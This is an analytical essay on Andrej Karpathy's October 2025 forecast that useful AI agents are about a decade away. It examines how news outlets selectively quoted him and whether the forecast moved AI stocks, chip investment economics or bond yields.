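
Karpathy's intuition comes from the history of self-driving. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later he told Patel that self-driving was "not even near done". Waymo had very few cars, they weren't economical, and he believed that people in remote centres were helping more than passengers realised. He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system, so his claim about remote help deserves little weight. He will call self-driving finished when people no longer need a driver's licence.

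thezvi says that Waymo "works great" already. According to his figures, it gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025, out of roughly 100 million ride-hailing trips a week in America. So it took about ten years to get from a perfect demonstration to a useful service in a few cities. If an agent worth hiring is like that service, and the coding agents of 2025 are like the ride around Palo Alto, the comparison points to about 2035. If it is more like the end of driver's licences, nobody knows how long it takes.

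Patel offered several reasons why agents might progress faster than self-driving cars did. He said that much of the time in self-driving went on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves you down the road. Language models and related models that handle images already have a lot of this. Moving an agent into a new kind of work might then be like taking a working self-driving car to another city, which is "hard but not like a 10-year-long task". Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed. He said the models generalise better than a special-purpose driving system but still make mistakes and have many gaps. This reply is thin, because Patel's objection depends on how much of the decade of self-driving work went on perception, and Karpathy, who ran Tesla's vision team, was unusually well placed to estimate that.

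Patel also pointed out that copying software is cheap. To serve another customer, an AI company starts another session, while a robotaxi company has to build another car. Karpathy fully agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. But cheap copying only shortens the wait between the first employable agent and the millionth, and Karpathy's ten-year estimate was for the first. He added that law, insurance and public attitudes would also slow agents down, and wondered what the equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be for agents.

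Karpathy also said that serious software needs as much care as driving, since one security hole can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel said people often attribute the slow arrival of self-driving to the harm a failure can do. A human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, he said, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy's comparison is fair for a bank, but a lot of office work is reviewed before it has any effect, whereas a collision can't be undone. The number of nines of reliability an agent needs therefore depends on the job. It is lowest where a person checks everything, and in those jobs the agent is still mostly a tool.

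One commenter in the Hacker News thread concluded from Patel's earlier interview with the AI researcher Richard Sutton that AGI "is not just a matter of adding more 9s". That seems right, because adding nines makes an agent more reliable at what it can already do. An agent that forgets last week's instructions won't start remembering them because its reliability on everything else rises from 99% to 99.9%. Karpathy's decade has to cover both improving reliability and adding the missing abilities, and he never said how much time he allotted to each.

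### Some hard cases

Karpathy expected call centres to be among the first workplaces to change, because calls are short, similar and purely digital. He imagined AI taking 80% of the volume and passing the other 20% to people, who would also supervise teams of five AIs. Such an AI is clearly an agent in Willison's sense and not AGI, but it is harder to say whether it counts as a hired worker.

If one AI could handle as many calls as one person, a call centre with 100 staff could use 80 AIs to take most of its calls, with 16 people supervising them and 20 dealing with the rest. The company would then need 36 people instead of 100, so AI would have replaced 64 employees, even though the company wouldn't let any of the AIs work unsupervised. The finance director would say that the company has hired AI workers, while the supervisors would say that they have a new tool. Karpathy said he would wait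 a year or two before drawing conclusions, because he half expected companies to pull back and rehire some of the people.

Most people in the industry would use the term AGI for an AI that could do every desk job as well as a person but couldn't do physical work. That AI would fail the original definition Karpathy says he has always kept to, and a plumber's work is surely part of "an arbitrary job in the world". He told Patel that he expected AI to take over physical work "some amount of time later" than digital work. If his ten-year forecast includes physical work, he must expect AI to do desk jobs sooner, and the forecast is bolder than most of his listeners assumed.

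Willison would refuse to call an agent staff even if it prepared a company's tax returns better than any accountant the company could employ, because nobody can hold it responsible for a mistake. If staff have to be accountable, neither better models nor more time will help. But companies already hand their taxes to outside firms whose employees they can't discipline, and they sue the firm if something goes badly wrong. The firm that sells the agent could take responsibility in the same way. Karpathy only asked whether you would rather give the work to the agent, and with that guarantee many companies would.

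## How the press and technology commentators read it

Karpathy's interview appeared on Friday 17 October 2025. Over the next week, reporters and newsletter writers read his forecast as comfort for office workers, a threat to the AI boom, proof that language models had failed, or a plea for patience. They all had the same recording and follow-up post, and differed mostly in which few sentences they picked out. The reporters usually picked the discouraging ones.

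### "A decade before they even work"

Fortune headlined Coacci's 20 October article with the claim that agents "will take a decade before they even work". All the Karpathy quotes she takes from the podcast come from one 42-second answer, about a minute into the interview. Just before that answer, he had called the early agents "extremely impressive". Coacci mentions that he uses them but leaves out the praise.

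Coacci was writing for people worried about their jobs. Her article told them the technology was "still far from perfect", but left out Karpathy's prediction that call centres would be among the first workplaces to change. She did report the research firm Gartner's finding that half of the organisations planning big cuts in customer service staff were abandoning those plans.

She also wrote that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed. The figure seems to come from a much-quoted MIT study. Timothy B. Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that the study's 95% figure applied only to custom tools built for businesses, and that pilots using general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time.

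Business Insider drew on the same 42 seconds. Its story, preserved in a copy on the blog Mission Everywhere as *OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy says it will take a decade*, sums up Karpathy's opinion of agents as "not that impressed". He had said nearly the opposite a minute into the interview. The reporter supported this summary with a LinkedIn post from the year before, in which Quintin Au of the data company Scale AI estimated that AI makes a mistake in about 20% of its actions. At that rate, an agent has roughly a one-in-three chance of completing five actions without an error. But Karpathy pointed out in the interview that Claude Code and Codex hadn't existed a year earlier, so Au's figure described older systems.

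The Business Insider reporter made better use of the follow-up post. The story includes Karpathy's complaint that the industry was "overshooting the tooling w.r.t. present capability" and his wish for an agent that would ask when it wasn't sure. The reporter also explains that Karpathy wrote the post because he talks fast and some listeners couldn't follow everything he had said.

Some writers also reported a slower forecast than Karpathy gave. He told Patel that the work would take "about a decade". Roytburg wrote in Fortune that AGI was "at least a decade away". Çıtak (2025), in *Karpathy*, an article for the technology site Dataconomy, said the same of working agents, and Parekh wrote "a decade or more". "About a decade" could mean seven years or thirteen, but "at least a decade" rules out seven. If ten years was Karpathy's 50% date, "at least" removes the half of his forecast in which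 the work is finished sooner. Readers would have no reason to suspect a change, because the number is still ten years.

Çıtak's headline put agents "a decade away from viability", but Karpathy's decade was for agents you would hire as workers. He already used existing agents as tools.

Two other outlets were more careful in their headlines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* gave no date in its title. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* went on to specify that agents were years away from "matching industry hype". That is a much better summary of his complaint because it tells the reader whose expectations he was disputing.

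### Fortune's bubble

Roytburg's 21 October article did the most to connect the interview with a crash. The only support for the headline's question, whether Karpathy had just popped the AI bubble, is a post on X by Prithvir Jhaveri, who runs a prediction-market aggregator. "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will," he wrote. Roytburg gives no share prices, and none of her quotations from Karpathy mention a bubble. Karpathy had said on the podcast that he didn't know that anyone was overbuilding data centres.

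Her article is more balanced than its headline. In the ninth paragraph she reports that Karpathy denied his forecast was gloomy and called ten years "a very bullish timeline for AGI". She adds that ten years is slow for Silicon Valley, and gives Altman's and Musk's dates to show why. Readers who got that far had most of what they needed to judge the forecast.

Roytburg's Fortune article reported that Karpathy considered ten years fast and that his timeline was five to ten times more pessimistic than other people's. It left out his view that the timeline was "still quite optimistic" next to those of "AI deniers and skeptics", so readers saw his forecast compared only with earlier dates. Business Insider printed the full comparison, which placed him between the enthusiasts and the sceptics, but omitted "very bullish", so its readers did not learn that he thought ten years was fast.

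Roytburg also gave a different account of what was holding AI back, listing long-horizon planning, structured reasoning and safe system design as the hardest unsolved problems. She left out continual learning, which Karpathy included when Patel asked him about the bottlenecks. Without it, his forecast of a decade is harder to understand.

### What Karpathy called "slop"

The most widely repeated word from the interview was "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The Economic Times' *AGI is still a decade away, today's AI agents are slop* (2025) applied it to "today's generation of autonomous AI systems", which would include agents that answer customer emails or book flights.

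The remark came after Patel asked why coding models had been so little help with nanochat. Karpathy said that besides pushing the standard component on him, they added unnecessary protective checks and used outdated commands. He could clean up their code, but he called the agents "not net useful". Patel then asked why the models couldn't add techniques that researchers had already published. "They know, but they don't fully know," Karpathy replied. He meant that a model might be familiar with a technique but fail to fit it to the assumptions of his program.

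He then praised GPT-5 Pro, the model he used for his hardest questions. He would paste in the whole program, wait up to 20 minutes, and often get an answer that was "surprisingly good" compared with a year before. He said only after this that the industry was "trying to pretend like this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." Two sentences later he said "The models are amazing." He ended by saying he preferred autocomplete, where the programmer starts typing and the model finishes the line, but would sometimes use an agent.

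It isn't clear what "it" refers to in the "slop" quotation. John Coogan took it to mean the code that leading models write, and thezvi took it to mean vibe coding. Both readings fit the conversation, since Karpathy was comparing the industry's talk of autonomous programmers with his own experience of trying them on nanochat. He wasn't discussing agents in customer service. The Economic Times ended its quotation at "We're at this intermediate stage", just before "The models are amazing." Roytburg included those words, but far below the "slop" quotation and in a passage about agents in general.

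The Economic Times was right about Karpathy's general opinion of agents, though. He had already told Patel that agents "just don't work" as employees, and he used the word "slop" loosely throughout the interview. In thezvi's summary, he also said that learning from a chatbot was very valuable but still felt like slop, and he applied the word to much of the web text used to train models. If he could use it for something he found very valuable, it was a milder insult than it looks in a headline. thezvi also suspects that Karpathy sets an extremely high bar for code and works on problems that are unusually hard for AI.

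The Economic Times also quotes Karpathy as calling reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, "terrible, but everything else is much worse". That wording appears to come from the podcast's publicity, as it closely matches Patel's description of the episode. In the transcript, Karpathy says that "everything that we had before it" was worse. He was comparing it with older methods, and he expected someone to invent a better one.

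The short version of Karpathy's remark kept circulating without its context. In 2026, Wiblin began his account of Karpathy's reversal by saying that Karpathy had called AI agents "slop". By March, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Karpathy said he had been suffering from "psychosis" as agents changed the way he worked, with December as the tipping point. The reversal looks much bigger if his original remark was about all agents than if it was about unsupervised code for an unusual project.

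### A joke about guns and a real "whiplash"

thezvi reprints Coogan's post at length. It begins "It's over. Andrej Karpathy popped the AI bubble." Coogan then tells his readers to sell their AI shares and invest in "food, water, shelter, and guns". He also declares that the internet is overhyped, that computers are pretty much useless and that "even the steam engine is mid", which is slang for mediocre. Nobody who read as far as the steam engine could have taken this for investment advice.

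Coogan opens the next paragraph with "Obviously it's not actually that bad" and says in the same sentence that the tech community was "experiencing whiplash" after hearing Richard Sutton and Karpathy on Patel's podcast. His serious claim was about how people in tech felt.

TBPN Digest mistook the joke in Coogan's post for panic. Roytburg left out the joke and quoted his serious remark about whiplash, but she started the quotation after "Obviously it's not actually that bad, but", which made Coogan sound more alarmed than he was. TBPN Digest also points out that no major AI laboratory publicly disputed the interview, and takes this as a sign of either agreement or strategy. It is weak evidence for both, since companies don't comment on most podcasts.

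Sutton's interview helps explain why listeners were ready for bad news. Sutton, a Turing Award winner best known for his work on reinforcement learning, had appeared on the same show a few weeks before Karpathy and, in Roytburg's account, called language models a "dead end". One reader in the Hacker News thread on the Karpathy interview, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, recalled that Patel had assumed a system that understands language must have a model of the world, and that Sutton had immediately rejected this.

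Karpathy spent part of his interview disagreeing with Sutton, though someone who had just heard Sutton say that the industry was taking the wrong approach could easily hear Karpathy's ten-year forecast as more of the same criticism. According to Karpathy, Sutton wants to build something like an animal, which learns from its own experience of the world. Karpathy replied that animals are a poor model because evolution has already built so much into them. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. He said that AI companies were building "ghosts" that imitate what people have written, and that this had given them a useful starting point.

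Karpathy also doubted that people use reinforcement learning, Sutton's speciality, for much of their thinking, and called the method itself "terrible". He thought that imitating text was what had worked, whereas Sutton thought the industry relied on it too much. Both men expected today's methods to fall short of AGI, but for conflicting reasons. If Sutton was right that language models were a dead end, Karpathy's ten years was probably too optimistic, because he expected to build on them.

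Coogan, Gary Marcus (a cognitive scientist and AI critic) and the Hacker News reader all mentioned the two interviews together, which suggests that Sutton influenced how people heard Karpathy. Nobody can say how people would have reacted if Sutton's interview hadn't come first.

### The sceptics' claim of vindication

Marcus (2025), in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, made the strongest claim to have been right all along. He listed five blows to the idea that language models were close to AGI. The first three were an Apple paper in June on the limits of "reasoning" models, the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August, and Sutton's agreement with him in September. The fourth was Karpathy's interview, and in the fifth, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly corrected an OpenAI researcher's claims about mathematics. The Czech news aggregator Marigold.cz (2025) archived the post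 on 18 October, the day after the interview, so Marcus had reached the pessimistic reading before Fortune published anything.

His full title claims that AGI is not imminent and that large language models "are not the royal road to getting there". Karpathy's interview supports the first claim if "imminent" means within a couple of years, but it gives much less support to the second. Karpathy told Patel that "you have to get the language model first" when describing his own early failure to build an agent. When Patel asked what AI would look like in ten years, Karpathy guessed that it would probably still be a giant neural network trained in much the same way as today's.

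Marcus could reply that Karpathy expected a lot to change. Lee quotes Karpathy as saying that he expected a major update to the algorithms for training language models, and that "three or four or five more" would have to follow. If each is as big as the move to reinforcement learning, the result may not look much like a language model. But Karpathy talked about adding missing parts to the models, whereas Marcus thought that anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI was "delusional". Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that Marcus said in December that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution, though AGI could.

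Marcus and Karpathy also wanted the industry to build different things. Lee, who shared a conference panel with Marcus that October, reports that Marcus advised companies to concentrate on tools for particular problems, such as AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. Karpathy wanted a general assistant that would work alongside him and explain what it was doing.

According to Coogan, Yann LeCun, then an AI researcher at Meta, and the economist Tyler Cowen also felt vindicated. He quoted neither, so this shows only how he imagined they had taken the news.

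thezvi objects to the whole idea of vindication here. He writes that you look good when your predictions match what happens, "not when others also predict". This goes a little too far, because a well-informed person changing his mind is some evidence. But Karpathy hadn't changed his mind about the decade. He had used almost the same slogan in January 2025, nine months before Marcus listed him among the blows of "the last few months". Anyone who had read the January post learned more about his reasons in October, but very little about his date.

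### The middle reading

In *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away*, written for the venture-capital newsletter Newcomer, Weber and Renbarger (2025) called Karpathy's comments "a bucket of cold water for the industry". They contrasted him with two sceptics, Marcus and the writer Ed Zitron, who they said believe that fundamental limits will stop generative AI's progress, while Karpathy expects it to keep advancing in small steps. They noted that he wasn't joining the people who were "crying bubble".

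Lee also placed Karpathy between two extremes. Earlier that month, Lee had attended a conference in Berkeley where many people expected superhuman AI soon. He took part in a role-playing exercise that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* organised, and heard a talk by Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. At the other extreme was Zitron, who expects OpenAI to collapse within a few years. Lee heard in Karpathy a "palpable frustration with both extremes", and quoted him saying that much of what he read on Twitter made no sense to him and that he was "overall very bullish on technology".

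The transcript supports this middle reading better than it supports the bubble story or Marcus's reading. In the interview, Karpathy criticised the industry's promises and the state of its tools, but he also said that the problems were solvable. In his follow-up post, he explicitly placed himself between the San Francisco partygoers and the deniers.

But commentators who took the middle reading had their own idea of what counts as slow. Weber and Renbarger introduced their main item with the words "AGI May Be a Distant Dream", an odd description of something that might arrive in about a decade. They illustrated steady progress with Amazon, which had been automating its warehouses since it bought the robotics company Kiva in 2012. Amazon now expected robots to replace more than half a million jobs and aimed to automate 75% of its operations. Each year's progress may have looked modest from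 inside the warehouses, but the combined change is very large.

Lee compares AI to electric motors, which went on sale in the 1880s but weren't widely used in factories until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their buildings around them. He expects companies to need years or decades to reorganise around AI too. This delay starts once a technology works, whereas Karpathy's ten years was the time needed to make agents work. If Lee is right and the delays don't overlap much, the economic effects would come later than Karpathy's date alone suggests, with most offices changing well after 2035.

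Lee also recalls "nodding along". Parekh wrote that he had been stressing the same point for almost two years, and Marcus reminded readers that he had "tried to tell you for years". Karpathy talked for more than two hours and qualified most of what he said, so it isn't surprising that all three found support for what they already thought. Their agreement with him is therefore little evidence that he was right.

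### What a few articles can show

Comparing these articles with the transcript reveals particular errors. Karpathy didn't say "at least a decade", and his remark about slop was about code. The articles can't show how the media as a whole treated him, because they are mostly from business and technology publications, are nearly all in English, and don't include outlets that ignored the interview.

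These accounts are not independent. Coacci and the Business Insider reporter relied on the same 42 seconds of the interview, and Roytburg and the Economic Times built their stories around the same "slop" answer. When several outlets give the same impression of a long interview, they may only have chosen the same short clip.

Reporters' taste for strong words explains the gloomy coverage of Karpathy's October interview better than a dislike of AI does, although the three examples here can't settle it. The interview contained "slop" and "they just don't work", and its more cheerful lines, such as "the problems are tractable", make duller headlines. Fortune later used the equally dramatic word "psychosis" for Karpathy's experience with agents that had become very useful. In 2024, Fox Business had turned Altman's hedged remark about superintelligence into an exciting headline without the hedge.

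To test this properly, a researcher would collect every article that mentioned the interview in the two weeks after it, along with coverage of Altman's essay. People who hadn't seen either original would then judge whether each article made the forecast sound fast or slow. If the press mostly likes drama, articles about Altman should make his forecast sound too hopeful about as often as articles about Karpathy make his sound too gloomy.

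## Whether a decade was bad news for investors

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future income can support. Suppose a share will pay its owner $5 a year forever, and investors want a 10% return. The share is worth $50. If people pay $120 because they expect to sell it for $150 next month, that is a bubble, and it bursts when they stop expecting to find a buyer at a higher price. Prices don't always follow the mood on X. People there can despair while prices hold, and rising interest rates can lower prices even if everyone still loves the technology.

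Fortune's headline about popping the bubble was therefore a question about prices, and prices are public.

### Monday 20 October

Patel published the interview on a Friday, so the first full trading day after it was Monday 20 October 2025. According to Associated Press' *Wall Street rallies and gets near its all-time high* (2025), the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 1.1% that day, to 0.3% below its record, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose 1.4%. Briefing.com's market report *Major averages back on the verge of record highs* (2025) lists the main index of semiconductor shares up 1.6% and AMD, a rival of Nvidia, at an all-time high.

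TBPN Digest reported that Amazon rose 1.3% and Oracle fell nearly 5%. It was right about Oracle, which closed down 4.85% at $277.18, according to Zacks' *Oracle (ORCL) Stock Dips While Market Gains* (2025). Its Amazon figure was a little low, since the Associated Press reported a gain of 1.6%. Nvidia slipped about 0.3%, to $182.64, judging by the prices MarketBeat (2025) gives for the following days.

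Oracle is the company whose shares the forecast is most likely to have hurt. It had agreed to build data centres for OpenAI in a deal that TBPN Digest puts at roughly $300 billion over five years, so it would suffer badly if AI paid off late. But half an hour before the market closed, when Oracle was the worst performer in the S&P 500, Briefing.com's *Major averges just below all-time closing levels* (2025) attributed the fall to the financial weekly Barron's, which had published a mixed opinion of the shares.

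Ford (2025), in *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand*, reported that Oracle's shares also fell that Friday, by as much as 8.2%, after the company presented its long-range targets. The drop suggested that investors had hoped for more from its AI business. The shares had risen 88% that year up to the Thursday. Brad Sills, an analyst at Bank of America, thought the main question was how quickly Oracle could supply enough data centres, given shortages of land, energy and chips. That is a worry about building too little, so it is hard to attribute to a forecast that AGI is ten years away.

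Other investors doubted that the work was profitable. A news report had put Oracle's margin on some AI contracts at 14%, and the company responded with an example of a $60 billion project that would earn 35%, or $21 billion. At 14%, the same project would earn $8.4 billion. Anurag Rana of Bloomberg Intelligence said the disclosure could help calm those concerns.

### What one day of trading can show

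Economists use event studies to test whether a piece of news moved a share's price. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then use that to calculate its expected return on the day, given the market's move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. If a share usually rises 1.5% when the index rises 1%, and it rises 2% on a day when the index rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.5%.

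The simplest version assumes that every share moves one-for-one with the market. On that assumption, you subtract the S&P 500's gain of 1.07% from each company's change:

| Company | Change on 20 October | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | +3.21% | +2.1% |
| Amazon | +1.6% | +0.5% |
| Nvidia | about −0.3% | −1.4% |
| Oracle | −4.85% | −5.9% |

Nvidia lagged the market on a day when other chip makers did well, and its abnormal return was worse still if it normally moves more than the market does. But this is weak evidence of a Karpathy effect, because a forecast that AI would arrive late should also have hurt AMD, which sells the same kind of chip to the same kind of customer. The shortfall was also small compared with Nvidia's daily moves, which averaged about 2.1%, up or down, between 22 and 31 October, according to the daily prices in Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*.

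A lot of other news arrived the same day. An outage at Amazon's cloud service disrupted websites around the world and should have pushed Amazon's shares down, so the company's abnormal return combines the effect of the outage with any effect of Karpathy's remarks. Apple rose 3.9% on reports of strong iPhone sales. Reuters (2025) credited the day's rally to good company earnings, a White House hint that the government shutdown would end that week, and Donald Trump's softer tone on Chinese tariffs. Some small banks also recovered from a scare over bad loans. The market reports from Reuters, the Associated Press and Briefing.com don't mention the interview.

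The Friday release makes the market's reaction even harder to measure. Anyone who listened that afternoon could have sold before the close, so part of any reaction would be in Friday's prices, mixed with the response to Oracle's targets. Everyone else had the weekend to consider the interview, and Monday's opening prices also reflected two days of trade and political news.

Even without all this, the effect would probably have been too small to see. Suppose a fifth of a company's share price depends on profits that will start when AGI arrives, and investors want a 10% return. Moving the arrival from five years away to ten cuts the value of those profits by about 38%, so the share should fall by about 7.6% if every investor adopts Karpathy's date. If they move only a tenth of the way towards it, which would be a large shift for one podcast to cause, the share should fall by about 0.8%, less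 than Nvidia moves on most days.

Monday's prices rule out a crash but not a modest loss. Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, so a 0.8% fall would have cost its shareholders over $30 billion without standing out on a chart.

The people who linked the interview to a crash ran a prediction-market aggregator and a talk show. Professional investors quoted that day discussed other subjects. Matthew Keator, a wealth manager, told Reuters that companies could focus on earnings because uncertainty about taxes and tariffs had subsided for now.

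### The weeks that followed

Eight days after the Monday that followed the interview, the S&P 500, the Nasdaq and the Dow Jones all closed at records. After Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had over $500 billion in orders through 2026 for its newest chips, its shares passed $200 for the first time since their last split, Briefing.com reported in *NVIDIA rally pushes major averages to record highs* (2025). By 29 October they were about 13% above their price on that Monday.

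Investor sentiment worsened at the end of the month. On 30 October the S&P 500 fell 1%, and Fortune (2025) reported that investors seemed unnerved by Meta's and Microsoft's plans to increase spending sharply. AI shares recovered for a few days, and on 3 November Nvidia was up 54.1% for the year, according to Newsday (2025). By 11 November Nvidia was falling again, and Stan Choe of the Associated Press described "another return toward Earth" in *Sinking Nvidia keeps Wall Street's gains in check* (2025).

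Oracle did much worse. Its shares peaked at $345.72 on 10 September and had fallen 43% by late November, a drop Barchart (2025) attributed to high valuations and fears of an AI bubble. On 11 December they fell another 14.5% in early trading, even though Oracle had just reported a higher profit than analysts expected. Fortune (2025) said the cause was doubt about whether the company's AI spending would pay off.

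None of these explanations depends on Karpathy. They refer to spending plans, debt and valuations, and they follow announcements by the companies themselves. Investors also had the interview for almost two weeks before the first of these falls, and AI shares reached new highs in that time. The timing isn't evidence that he changed the background mood and that prices followed once other bad news arrived. That is possible, but it would be equally possible if shares had fallen in January or June.

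In November, investors worried about whether companies would earn back their money before it ran out. A ten-year forecast should raise a similar worry, because the outcome depends on how soon AI becomes valuable.

### Chips that wear out before 2035

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of AI chips in 2025 and writes them off evenly over five years, at $20 billion a year. If it bought the chips only to sell AI that can replace an employee, and that AI arrives in 2035, as Karpathy expects, the chips will be fully written off by 2030, five years before the company has anything to sell.

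The write-off understates the problem, because investors also want a return. To recover $100 billion over five years with a 10% annual return, the company needs about $26 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. If it earns nothing until 2035, it has to buy a second set of chips in 2030 to stay in business. By 2035 it would need about $420 billion to recover both purchases with the 10% return, and the second set would be worn out too.

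Buying chips in 2025 to sell AGI in 2035 makes no financial sense, because it would be much cheaper to wait and buy better chips in 2034. This is why TBPN Digest calls the life of a data centre the real deadline, regardless of when researchers expect AGI.

Five years is an accounting convention, though, and old chips can still do less demanding work. Buildings and power connections last much longer. If $60 billion of the $100 billion goes on chips and the rest on buildings that last 20 years, the annual cost falls from $20 billion to $14 billion, and in 2035 the buildings still have half their value.

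Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. If half of both years' spending goes on equipment that lasts five years, the write-offs come to about $114 billion a year. Wachter and Wachter conclude that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion. They also infer from the spending that the firms think a large boom is likely enough to justify it.

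Weber and Renbarger made the same connection in the week of the interview. They thought gradual progress was probably better for society, but noted that the industry's economics were "built on a promise of imminent transformational change." Their worry is reasonable if the industry's funding depends on that promise.

### Money from partial tools

Companies had started paying for AI long before it could replace their staff. A programmer who saves two hours a week with AI has a reason to pay $100 a month for it, whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2060.

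OpenAI and Anthropic publish few accounts, so most of the evidence is run rates, and none of the figures below are audited. A company that takes in $2 billion in December has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it took in only $13 billion over the whole year. In OpenAI's case, the finance site Parameter gives projected revenue for 2025 as $13 billion, while Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's finance chief put annualised revenue above $20 billion.

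Anthropic told Reuters in October 2025 that its run rate was approaching $7 billion. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times reported that month that OpenAI's was over $40 billion. At the end of September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion, which is the least certain of these figures.

If these numbers are roughly right, the payback argument was too pessimistic about the first year. Oracle's $300 billion deal with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, more than four times what OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. If Axios is right, OpenAI's run rate had passed $60 billion by September 2026. AI had improved a great deal in those months, but customers were paying for existing tools, and most didn't need to decide whether AGI was near.

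Microsoft disclosed that its stake in OpenAI reduced its earnings for the September 2025 quarter by $4.1 billion. Parameter puts that stake at 32.5%, which implies that OpenAI, despite its revenue, lost about $12.6 billion in those three months. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, called Oracle an example of "bad behavior in the AI buildout" because it was relying on OpenAI, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google had the cash and customers to justify their expansion. He also pointed out that renting out AI chips earns much thinner margins than Oracle's core business.

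Some of the revenue may also be circular. If an AI company raises money from investors and spends it on cloud computing, the cloud company reports sales that would stop if the investors lost confidence. A later AGI date could then hurt a cloud company even though its own customers never planned to wait for AGI.

Investors continued to watch near-term sales closely. In 2026, Oracle's shares fell about 4% on doubts about OpenAI's growth, according to the stock-research site TIKR. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost nearly 10%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 3.5%. Oracle's latest quarter had been excellent, but its OpenAI deal wasn't expected to bring in significant revenue until the following year. These shares moved more visibly on a one-year delay in sales than on Karpathy's forecast of a decade of agents.

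### Karpathy on overbuilding

In Patel's interview, Karpathy briefly discussed whether the industry was building too much computing capacity. He brought up the railways and then the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid cables for an internet that arrived about a decade later. He said that a lot of the very fast timelines he kept reading online were "just fundraising". But he also said, "I don't know that there's overbuilding." He thought people would use the new capacity, and mentioned the demand for ChatGPT and the coding agents.

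He criticised the forecasts that companies used to raise money, but he still expected customers for what the money bought. These opinions are consistent if partial tools are valuable enough. They also imply that he doesn't see his ten-year forecast as a reason to sell. But he is an engineer and gave no estimate of demand or cost, so his opinion about overbuilding deserves less weight than his opinion about agents.

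His telecoms comparison is more worrying for investors than he made it sound. The companies that laid the cables were right about the internet, but many of their shareholders lost their money because the traffic came too late. The cables at least stayed usable until demand arrived, as a railway line can, but chips bought in 2025 won't be useful to customers who arrive in 2035. An AI boom that was right about the technology but ten years early would therefore leave less usable infrastructure behind.

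The railways and cables also show that a technology can work even if investment in it was a bubble. A ten-year forecast can be optimistic about the technology and still be ruinous for a lender who needs to be repaid in 2029.

### What bond yields say about AGI

Share prices are a poor guide to what investors believe about AGI, because Nvidia's share price can rise on ordinary chip orders. Some economists have therefore looked at government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

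Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and might borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone in ten years also have less reason to save. Either way, there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise. Because real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They turned the post into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). A later version adds evidence from many countries that real rates over medium periods tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

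The standard formula behind this is roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living to an uneven one, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With γ equal to 1, growth that is ten percentage points faster raises the rate by ten points. Uncertainty about future consumption pulls the other way, because people save more when they are nervous.

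Suppose an investor expects AGI on Karpathy's date and a jump in growth afterward, so that the real interest rate is 2% for ten years and 12% after that. The yield on a 30-year bond should then average about 8.7%. If the investor gives this scenario only a 50% chance, and otherwise expects 2% throughout, the yield is about 3.9%. With a 10% chance it is 2.3%, barely above the 2% that someone who ignored AI would ask for. Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that most investors aren't sure of an early, explosive AGI, but they hardly rule out investors giving it a one-in-ten chance.

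Karpathy expects AGI to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. If investors agreed, AGI wouldn't affect interest rates no matter when it arrived, so we couldn't use bond yields to infer when they expect it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth. This matters because people may not respond to every kind by saving less. If you expected AI to produce an expensive drug that added thirty healthy years to your life, you might save heavily to afford it.

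*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how bond yields change when AI news arrives. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures yields on American government bonds from 30 trading days before each date to 30 trading days after.

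Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and checked how often those dates produced changes as large. Over a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability was about 4%. Over the longer window it was about 13%, which most economists wouldn't consider statistically significant.

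They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier at 17 of the 30 releases and later at the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved earlier.

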